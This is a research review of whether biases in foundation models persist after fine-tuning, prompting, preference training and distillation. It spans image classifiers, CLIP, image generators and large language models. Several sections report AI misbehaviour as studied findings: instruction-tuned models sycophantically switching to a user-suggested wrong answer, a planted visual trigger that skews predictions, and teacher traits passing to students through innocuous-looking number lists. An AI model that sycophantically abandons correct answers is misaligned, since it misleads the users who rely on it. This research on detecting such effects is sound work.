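The argument is exact only for linear models. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually weaken an old bias, and full fine-tuning of a deep network changes the features themselves. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether biases survive in practice.

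### Image classifiers

Salman and colleagues first planted an artificial bias. They stamped a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a dataset covering 1,000 kinds of object, and pretrained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on the altered dataset. They fine-tuned the classifier for other tasks on pictures without squares. Then they added the square to test pictures that the model had classified correctly and counted how many it then misclassified.

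When the researchers retrained only the last layer, the square caused more errors than in a model pretrained on clean pictures, and this held across the tasks they tried. They had replaced the old last layer with a random one, so the bias must have survived in the frozen features underneath. Retraining the whole network weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Other network designs resisted it better than ResNet-18 did. Stamping the square on more of the pretraining pictures made the foundation model more sensitive to it, but did not do the same to the fine-tuned model. A foundation model's developer therefore can't assume that a pattern will be harmless after fine-tuning because it is rare in the pretraining data.

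The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding squares to randomly chosen fine-tuning pictures, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This worked when they retrained the whole network, but some of the bias remained when they retrained only the last layer.

They found similar transfer with more natural biases. In one experiment, they pretrained a model on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of 485 dogs and 485 cats without people. A person in the picture still made the model more likely to predict "dog", whichever layers they had retrained.

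Another experiment trained models to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The 10,000 pretraining faces included 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The 10,000 fine-tuning faces were half old and half young, and came in three versions: all women, 80% women, and 50% women. In every version, the fine-tuned model was more sensitive to gender than a model pretrained on balanced faces. Updating all of the model's weights during fine-tuning did not prevent this. A developer could therefore fine-tune on balanced data and still inherit the bias from pretraining.

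In their last test, Salman and colleagues used biases that the pretrained model already had instead of planting one. Models pretrained on the ordinary ImageNet tend to label a picture "tennis ball" if it contains a round yellow shape, and "chainlink fence" if it contains a mesh pattern. They fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes that include neither tennis balls nor fences. Adding a mesh pattern to the test pictures still skewed the model's predictions heavily towards one class. The pattern did not affect a model trained only on CIFAR-10.

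The experiment involved fences and tennis balls rather than social stereotypes, but it shows that a fine-tuned model can have a weakness that nobody would think to test for after looking only at the fine-tuning data. To find it, the fine-tuner would need the original trainer's help or a good deal of luck.

### Biographies and online comments

Steed and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion with RoBERTa, a language model, which they fine-tuned for two tasks.

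The first task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies covering 28 jobs. The researchers removed the pronouns so that the model could not use them directly. For each occupation, they calculated the share of members whom the classifier identified correctly (the true-positive rate), then divided the rate for people who use "she" by the rate for people who use "he". The classifier correctly identified surgeons who use "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons who use "she", a ratio of about 0.77.

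The second task was to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags as toxic. Steed and colleagues compared this rate for all harmless comments with the rate for those that mention a particular group, using 50 terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". If the second rate is much higher, a website that uses the classifier will silence people for mentioning their identity.

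They also measured bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For the groups, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about people and scored how negative the added words were.

Next, they fine-tuned again after skipping pretraining, adding random noise to the model's representations of words, or applying a published debiasing method. These changes altered upstream bias a lot but had very little effect on the biography classifier. However strongly they applied the debiasing method, the gap for surgeons stayed at about 1.3. Even a model with no pretraining, which started from random weights, had much the same gaps. On the comments, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay".

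To compare the two sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

log(true-positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls.

With controls for differences between test sentences and between model versions, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the true-positive ratio. Reducing upstream bias by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. For surgeons, whose ratio was 0.77, the first change would raise the ratio to 0.82 and the second would barely affect it.

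The results for the comments were less one-sided. A 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group went with a 6.3% higher false-positive rate, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the foundation model's negative associations went with a 3.7% higher rate. The original trainer's contribution was therefore smaller, but far from negligible.

Balancing the fine-tuning data barely helped, although it should have if those data explain most of the bias. After Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation, the gaps still correlated with the original ones at 0.94. Their explanation is that balancing changes how many biographies of each kind there are, but not how people write them.

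They also tried deleting every comment that mentioned one of the groups. The original pattern of bias disappeared in a model without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09) but persisted in pretrained RoBERTa (0.93), which flagged a comment consisting only of the word "gay". RoBERTa had evidently learned that association from the web. The linear argument predicts this bias transfer, because fine-tuning on data that never mention a word can't correct what the model already associates with it. A cautious fine-tuner who deletes all mentions of a vulnerable group may therefore be removing the only examples that could have helped correct the bias.

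In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), Baksi, Singh and Joshi of the bank Wells Fargo repeated much of this work with BERT. Balancing the biographies failed again. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for words with representations close to those of "he" or "she", and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the bias for every occupation. A product built this way would probably have to delete the same words from each new biography it received. The fine-tuner could apply this remedy, but finding the words required access to the foundation model's internal representations, which many companies that rent out models don't provide.

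### Correcting an inherited bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) report the most encouraging results for fine-tuners in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They used ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, and always retrained all its layers.

Researchers first built a foundation model with a strong gender bias by training it to tell men from women. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 CelebA photographs to detect one of 11 attributes, and compared the false-positive rates for women and men. For seven attributes, the gendered model produced no more bias than the most biased of the other three, but it produced more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

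A model was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute it was learning was closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data, when that attribute was harder to learn than gender, and when there were few photographs. With about 512 photographs for earrings, or 4,096 for eye bags, the choice of foundation model no longer mattered.

Wang and Russakovsky then looked for ways to correct the bias with small datasets. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The most accurate model, fine-tuned on data with the same imbalance, wrongly reported eye bags more often in men than in women, by 46 percentage points. Fine-tuning on data in which women made up 30% cut the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, and the accuracy score fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85. Giving extra weight to existing photographs, which costs almost nothing, had a smaller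 effect, reducing the gap from 45 points to 34 and then 17.

New data also helped with underrepresentation. The researchers fine-tuned two models to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. One model had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, and the other on a more geographically diverse dataset. With 128 fine-tuning pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, the ImageNet model scored 8.4% and the other 13.1%. When 20% of the pictures came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet model scored 21.7%. About 13 more Dollar Street pictures therefore helped more than using the model pretrained on diverse data, although the score was still poor.

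These figures are strong evidence that a fine-tuner can often do something about an inherited bias, and with less work than the original trainer would need to rebuild its dataset. But Wang and Russakovsky knew which bias they were looking for, had labels for gender, and corrected one bias at a time. They did not study stereotyped portrayals, which they expect to transfer differently. They ask trainers to document their data and any known biases. Without that documentation, a fine-tuner may not know which pictures to add to correct a bias.

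### Why the three studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That explains why the yellow square bias survived balanced data only when the early layers were frozen, but not why some bias persisted in the CelebA model after full fine-tuning on balanced data. One possible reason is that the CelebA model was trained to sort old faces from young both before and during fine-tuning. It began fine-tuning with a fairly good method that relied partly on gender, so there was little error to push it towards a different one. By contrast, Wang and Russakovsky's gendered model had learned to recognise men and women, but not to connect either with eye bags.

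A more general explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the fine-tuning data contain the biased feature. Salman and colleagues mostly left it out, and the bias survived. The biographies that Steed and colleagues used are full of gendered wording even without pronouns, so RoBERTa had hundreds of thousands of examples from which to revise what it had learned. It could also learn the same bias again from them, since they came from the same web as the pretraining text. Changing the foundation model then makes little difference, because either the pretraining text or the biographies would be enough to produce the bias. When Steed and colleagues deleted the names of groups from the comments, their experiment became more like the one with the yellow square, and the result was similar.

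Whether a bias survives fine-tuning also depends on the kind of bias. As in pretraining, simply adding examples helps more with poor recognition than with an unwanted association. Correcting an association requires counterexamples, and someone has to suspect the association before looking for them.

How much to expect from a fine-tuner can reasonably depend on how much of the model it retrains and on what data. A company that retrains a whole model on thousands of varied examples has a fair chance to overwrite an inherited bias, and if the product is still biased, the company's own data are a likely cause. A clinic that retrains only the last layer on a few hundred recordings does not have that chance, especially if very few of its patients belong to the affected group.

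### Tests on newer models

These early experiments used small models such as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. Current foundation models have many billions. More recent work studies CLIP. Developers often connect its image encoder to a language model to build systems that can discuss pictures.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and trained only the connecting network so that the combined models could caption pictures and answer questions about them. They then compared bias before and after this training, using several measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnic bias. None of the 28 resulting correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and most were weak.

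They suggest that the ten models became nearly interchangeable because all of them had to adapt to the same language model. The average similarity between the models' representations of a set of pictures rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. They conclude that pretraining bias becomes "largely irrelevant" to downstream bias under this method.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Correlations also detect only differences between models. If all ten versions of CLIP shared a stereotype to the same degree, every derivative could inherit it and the study would still find no correlation. And if the combined models converge on the language model's way of representing things, they may inherit its biases instead of CLIP's.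 Those biases would still come from a foundation model, Microsoft's Phi-3.

Ramos and colleagues also found that upstream bias measurements depend heavily on the test pictures. Of the 29 versions of CLIP they started with, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures containing guitars. This may be one reason upstream scores predict so little about products. A low average bias score on a model card would not help a company whose customers mostly upload pictures of musicians.

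At the other extreme, some developers use a model without changing any weights. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, this way on matching pictures with text, and found that biases in the models' representations carried through to the results. In *Bias after Prompting*, a 2025 study from Apple, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues found the same for language models that developers adapt only by writing instructions. They call it dangerous to assume from earlier work that biases do not transfer. That work studied fine-tuning, so a company that has done no fine-tuning can't rely on it.

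### Derivative image generators

Image generators have far more derivatives than most classifiers, because hobbyists can fine-tune one at home with a few dozen pictures. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) examined 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, including foundation models and derivatives. They had each model draw 100 random objects three times. They combined three measurements into one score: how often the pictures failed to show the requested object, how far their contents differed from the prompt, and how unevenly unrequested objects appeared.

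Higher scores mean more bias. Foundation models averaged −1.60, almost the same as the −1.59 for derivatives tuned for realistic photographs. Derivatives tuned for art and anime were more biased, at −1.16 and −1.15. Their scores worsened over the period, while those of foundation models improved.

The audit provides little evidence about social bias, however, because its prompts named objects, not people. A model tuned to draw Pokémon scores badly because it draws Pokémon when someone asks for something else, which may be what its maker wanted. The result shows that fine-tuning can drastically change what a generator draws, but not whether an art model draws more or fewer female engineers than the model it was tuned from.

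Foundation models have not improved uniformly. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, scored worse in the same audit than the original 2022 release. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a similar pattern for gender. It compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 images, and SDXL's images were more skewed than those from both an older and a newer version. On average, the models showed women 20 to 46 percentage points less often than US employment figures. A fine-tuner that upgrades to a newer base model may therefore inherit more bias than before.

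Testing whether a derivative has kept its parent's social biases requires giving both models the same prompts about people. Two research groups have done this for accelerated versions of SDXL. An ordinary image generator starts from random noise and refines it over dozens of steps. An accelerated version is trained by distillation to produce a similar picture in a few steps, which takes much less computation.

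*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how closely the sex, race and age of the people in their images matched population statistics. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and scores can't fall below 50. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each accelerated model had changed from SDXL, using 32 prompts about occupations and 64 images per prompt. Its gender measure is zero if the skew stayed the same and positive if it grew. Its skin-tone measure is roughly the share of images that changed category, adjusted for chance.

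| Accelerated version | Match with population (SDXL itself: 89.3) | Added gender skew | Shift in skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 87.8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.9 | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 85.8 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

All three versions kept most of SDXL's bias, and by the first measure all three added a little. Luo and colleagues call this increase bias amplification through distillation. The two studies, however, rank the versions in opposite orders. Turbo came closest to the population figures but changed most from SDXL, while Lightning was furthest from the population figures and changed least. Both results could be correct because the measures differ. Lightning might have done worse on age, for example, which Yin and colleagues did not measure. Even so, a company looking for the fairest accelerated model would choose differently depending on which study it read.

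Stability AI made both SDXL and Turbo, so any bias that distillation added to Turbo came from the company that trained the original model, even though the bias appeared after pretraining.

Fine-tuners are clearly responsible for some harms. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examines CivitAI, a website where people share customised image generators, and cites research that found thousands of models there for making deepfakes of real people without their consent. Stable Diffusion's trainers made such models easier to build by releasing the weights, but a person who collects photographs of a particular woman and trains a model on them chose that purpose themselves.

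Fine-tuning can also undo the original trainer's correction of a bias. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) began with a copy of Stable Diffusion edited to draw men and women more equally in six professions. The researchers then fine-tuned it using full fine-tuning, LoRA, a LoRA variant called DoRA, and DreamBooth, which teaches a model to draw a particular person or object from a few photographs. All four methods weakened the correction in every profession, and full fine-tuning and DoRA generally weakened it most. So the methods that give a fine-tuner the best chance of overwriting an inherited bias are also the most likely to erase a correction, and a fine-tuner can't rely on the original trainer's test results after retraining the model.

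## Whether bias survives fine-tuning: large language models

The experiments on biographies and online comments used RoBERTa and BERT, which predict missing words, and fine-tuned them into classifiers with a single task. The models behind chatbots handle almost any request, and the data for their instruction tuning and preference training cover thousands of topics but rarely address any particular bias. If fine-tuning corrects only what its examples cover, as the linear argument suggests, much of what these models learned in pretraining should survive. Much of it does, but instruction tuning also produces some biases that the foundation model barely had.

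### Swapping the instruction data

One way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to swap the fine-tuning data of two foundation models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, from Google. OLMo's developers had instruction-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into instructions. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset three times, using a different random seed each time, which gave them 12 models.

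They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. In one test, a manager has to decide what share of some equipment to devote to a new testing procedure. The control version only asks for the share, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If a model answers 40% to the control version and 60% to the other, its score for anchoring (relying too heavily on a number it has just seen) is (60 − 40) ÷ 60 = 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the irrelevant number made no difference.

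Each model ended up with a list of 32 scores. The researchers grouped the models by foundation model, then by instruction dataset, and measured how well each grouping fitted the scores, using

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b).

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette score is the average of s over all the models. It is close to 1 if the groups are well separated and close to 0 if they overlap.

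Grouping by foundation model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining.

The foundation model mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same foundation were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared an instruction dataset. The researchers used LoRA and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, so they may have underestimated the effect of instruction data. Because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design, the experiment can't show that their pretraining data caused the difference. This matters less for responsibility, since the original trainer also chose the design.

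As a check, the researchers tested six derivatives of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on the Tulu-2 or ShareGPT dataset. Grouping the models by foundation model again scored higher than grouping them by dataset, at 0.096 against 0.014. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by foundation model would score highest by chance one time in ten.

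Most of the 32 biases are errors of reasoning, such as overvaluing something because one owns it or underestimating how long a job will take. The list includes stereotyping, but the average stereotyping score for each of the four combinations of model and dataset was between −0.06 and 0.02. These scores are too close to zero to distinguish from noise, so the experiment could not trace where stereotyping comes from. Results for another bias on the list, favouring one's own group, were erratic. T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.08, −0.04 and 0.67 with the three seeds. A fine-tuner that tests one training run for this bias could get a very different result from another run on the same data.

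### Values in reward models

Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, so pretraining could still influence it. Reward models do seem more likely to escape that influence, because their purpose is to represent the preferences of the people who compared the answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

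The researchers asked each model 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They had the model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, then compared the rankings of 263 words that psychologists have classified as expressing agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "love" and "friends".

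When the question asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.4, a ranking picked at random from the higher-scoring group would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

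Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the foundation models. Before any instruction tuning, Llama 3.2 3B already gave agency words relatively high probabilities, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. The researchers also compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. In every pair, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" and the Gemma model favoured "Love", and the gap mostly widened as the models got larger.

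A foundation model can influence a chatbot twice through preference training. In theory, this training produces a model that gives answer y to request x with probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) ÷ Z.

π₀ is the language model before preference training, r is the reward model's score, β sets how much the score counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original language model answers "love" twice as often as "freedom". If the reward model scores the two words equally, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If the reward model comes from the same foundation model and scores "love" one point higher, then with β = 1 the ratio rises to 2 × e, or about 5.4 to 1. A developer who keeps the chatbot close to the original language model, which is standard practice, preserves the bias in π₀, and the reward model can then add to it.

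To find out how much preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank with more data and more or less closed at about 100,000 pairs. But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

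Preference data may work slowly because people mostly compare full answers to everyday requests, and hardly any of these comparisons require a choice between love and freedom.

The method covers only one-word answers, and the training experiments used LoRA on models with only two or three billion parameters. A slight preference for "freedom" over "love" is also harmless by itself. But a fine-tuner that collects 50,000 comparisons from its own customers may reasonably think the resulting reward model represents those customers, when it partly reflects Meta's or Google's pretraining.

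### Biases that instruction tuning adds

Other biases hardly appear until instruction tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues tested how easily an irrelevant cue changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, July 2026). In the test for sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, the prompt includes a remark that the user believes the answer is C. Other tests insert an irrelevant fact, show worked examples with wrong answers, or make it look as if the model has already answered wrongly. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong answer the cue suggests.

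The researchers ran seven such tests on the foundation and instruction-tuned versions of five models.

| Model | Flips, foundation model | Flips, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These totals depend partly on how many questions each model could answer without a cue, so comparing rates is fairer. OLMo 2's developers have released a copy of the model from each stage of training, so Gupta and colleagues could see when the change happened. The foundation model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. After instruction tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the rate was 57.7%.

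A foundation model might be sensitive to such cues internally without acting on them. The researchers took the prompts on which each tuned model had flipped and those on which it had held firm, ran both sets through the matching foundation model, and compared its internal activity. Except in Qwen, whose foundation model already flipped often, they found only a faint difference, which was clearest when the user explicitly suggested an answer. So pretraining may enable a model to register a user's opinion, while instruction tuning makes that opinion affect its answers.

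That makes sense, because instruction tuning teaches a model to use whatever the user supplies. A foundation model is trained only to continue a text, not to please the person who wrote it.

Qwen is an exception. Its developer, Alibaba, has reported using earlier instruction-tuned models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, but they could not test it. If they are right, a model described as "pretrained only" may still show the effects of instruction tuning.

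The study used models with seven to nine billion parameters and made them answer with a single letter. In a small trial that let models reason before answering, the internal pattern was much weaker and mostly different, so the findings may not apply to models that reason at length.

### How both results can hold

These findings seem to conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who attribute cognitive biases mainly to pretraining, but the two studies made different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared each model before and after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues mostly compared tuned models with one another, so their groupings would not have revealed a bias that every instruction dataset produces to the same degree.

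A bias can also require both pretraining and fine-tuning. The table shows Itzhak and colleagues' scores for one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. The tuned scores are averages over three seeds.

| Foundation model | Before instruction tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
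| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Before tuning, neither model's score differed significantly from zero. Tuning on either dataset moved OLMo in one direction and T5 slightly in the other. Someone who looked only at OLMo before and after tuning would blame the tuning, and someone who looked only at the tuned models would blame pretraining. (The example is a favourable one, since the researchers included this bias because they already knew that the two models differed on it.)

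In Porter and colleagues' terms, the original trainer and the instruction tuner can both be causally responsible for such a bias, because each contributed something necessary to it. Meta did both the original training and the instruction tuning for the version of Llama that flipped nearly 6,000 times, so anyone who fine-tunes that version inherits its sycophancy from Meta, even though pretraining produced almost none of it.

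The fine-tuner could instead start from the untuned foundation model and use its own instruction data. But all five instruction-tuned models flipped often, despite coming from different developers, so the fine-tuner's own data might well produce the same fault, for which the fine-tuner alone would be responsible.

### Gender stereotypes and prompts

Gender stereotypes follow a different pattern, because the foundation model already has them and instruction tuning weakens them only a little. The evidence comes from the Apple researchers who studied adaptation by prompting, first in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) and then in the larger study by Sivakumar and colleagues.

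Both studies used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In "The carpenter phoned the nurse because he was running late," for example, the model has to identify who was late. The right answer is "unknown", because "he" could be either person. In other sentences, it is clear who the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he", minus how often it chose it when the pronoun was "she". If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of the "he" sentences and 45% of the "she" sentences, its bias for carpenters is 35 percentage points. The overall score is the average size of these gaps across 40 occupations, ignoring their direction.

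Instruction tuning reduced Mistral 7B's score from 40.9 to 34.1 and Falcon 40B's from 30.9 to 29.5. Scores for individual occupations before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 and 0.98, so the models kept almost exactly the same stereotypes in a slightly weaker form.

Prompting changed the pattern just as little. The researchers measured the instruction-tuned models' bias in two ways, by having them continue a sentence and by having them answer a multiple-choice question about it. The correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon and Mistral. On a separate test, the correlation was also high for age (at least 0.98), but in some models it was as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

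The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is high. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 22.0 to 9.9 with the multiple-choice prompt, although the correlation was still 0.94. The form of the question changed how strongly the model stereotyped people but barely changed which jobs it associated with men or women. Llama 3 8B was also more biased when sentences were ambiguous, scoring 48.7 on ambiguous sentences and 7.3 on clear ones with the same kind of prompt. A company can therefore reduce bias by giving the model the facts it needs, if those facts are available.

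Instructing Llama 3 8B to be fair reduced its bias very little. When Mackraz and colleagues told it to promote gender equality, its bias score fell from 27.8 to 25.8. Telling it to embrace misogyny raised the score to 32.8.

More elaborate prompts sometimes worked much better. Sivakumar and colleagues tried a published technique that asks the question with neutral placeholders, then repeats it with the original words. This cut Llama 3 8B's score to 5.7 and weakened the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed at 0.95 for Mistral and 0.93 for Falcon. They also told Llama 3 8B that most people in stereotypically female occupations were men and that most people in stereotypically male ones were women. This cut the score to 9.3 and partly reversed the stereotypes, but few employers would want a recruitment tool that relies on false statements.

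The studies establish only correlations. But each comparison of prompts used identical weights, so the shared pattern most likely came from the model's earlier training. A deployer that can only write prompts should test its product for stereotypes, but it can't promise to remove them.

### Political slant

Political slant also seems to shrink under instruction tuning without changing direction. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open-weight models from developers in the United States, China, Canada and France. They wrote sentences that contain enough information to answer a question, such as whether someone has a conflict of interest, and then swapped the name in each sentence. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the name.

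Across 984 politicians, the models were more negative about right-wing and far-right figures than about centrists and those on the left. They were also more favourable to Western countries than to countries in the Global South. Both patterns appeared in foundation models, and instruction tuning weakened them but did not remove them. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones, so a fine-tuner who switches to a larger model for better performance may also inherit more bias.

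The direction of the bias also stayed the same across model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, and across prompts in English, Russian and Chinese. The models even rated China less favourably when prompted in Chinese. Elbouanani and colleagues think English-language training data shaped the models' judgements in every language.

Their scores cover only classification tasks, so they don't show how the models would write about the same politicians at length. Comparing released models also can't show which part of instruction tuning weakened the slant. But the result suggests that a company can't assume a Chinese foundation model will favour China on every task.

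### Traits that pass through distillation

A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can apparently pick up one of the teacher's traits even if the outputs have nothing to do with that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love cats and had it write lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

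If social biases spread in this way, a person checking the training data would not find them, because the data would show only lists of numbers. Experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained. This suggests that much of the signal lies in which numbers the teacher uses most often. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student derive from the same model, although traits can pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of topics.

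Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 lists from a teacher model biased toward a particular animal. The effect depended on the LoRA rank, which sets how many values the fine-tuner trains. It was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent with full fine-tuning.

How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, the model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. A fine-tuner could therefore test a model without its usual system prompt, find nothing wrong, and then release a product that shows the trait.

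Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies there. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which are very different from racial stereotypes. For now, subliminal learning is a reason to test a student model's behaviour as well as its data, but it is unlikely to explain most biased products.

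### Censorship in derivatives of Chinese models

A teacher's outputs can also pass on a bias openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of R1, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On politically sensitive topics, R1 often skips the reasoning and gives a stock answer that praises China, or occasionally refuses to answer. For *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored in one of these ways but that two OpenAI models and one from Meta did not treat as harmful. The prompts covered subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre.

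DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, using about 800,000 samples. The smaller models censored only roughly 15 to 30 of the same 10,030 prompts (0.15% to 0.30%). DeepSeek's samples probably contained very few censored answers.

Adding a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan would have been enough to change the result. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of these answers. With ten of them, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. It also censored more questions on other Chinese topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a fine-tuner that ran only the usual benchmarks would not have noticed. A fine-tuner can easily guard against this by searching R1's answers for sensitive topics before training on them.

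The low rates for DeepSeek's own students do not prove that these models are politically neutral, because *R1dacted* counted refusals and stock answers. A model can discuss Taiwan at length while favouring the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues produced that kind of slant in Llama 2 through pretraining text alone.

Censorship can also come from a website instead of a model. A downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but the official web version was much stricter. A company that fine-tunes the downloaded weights does not inherit the website's extra restrictions, and anyone who judges the weights by the website will overestimate their bias.

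A derivative that starts from R1's own weights is more likely to keep the censorship, so the American company Perplexity tried to remove it by further training. It identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in the model card for the resulting model, *R1 1776*. *R1dacted* tested this model on its 10,030 prompts and found none of R1's forms of censorship.

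Retraining may have worked so well because R1 picked up much of its censorship late in training. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in making R1, censored only 13% of the prompts. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers had picked prompts that R1 was sure to fail.

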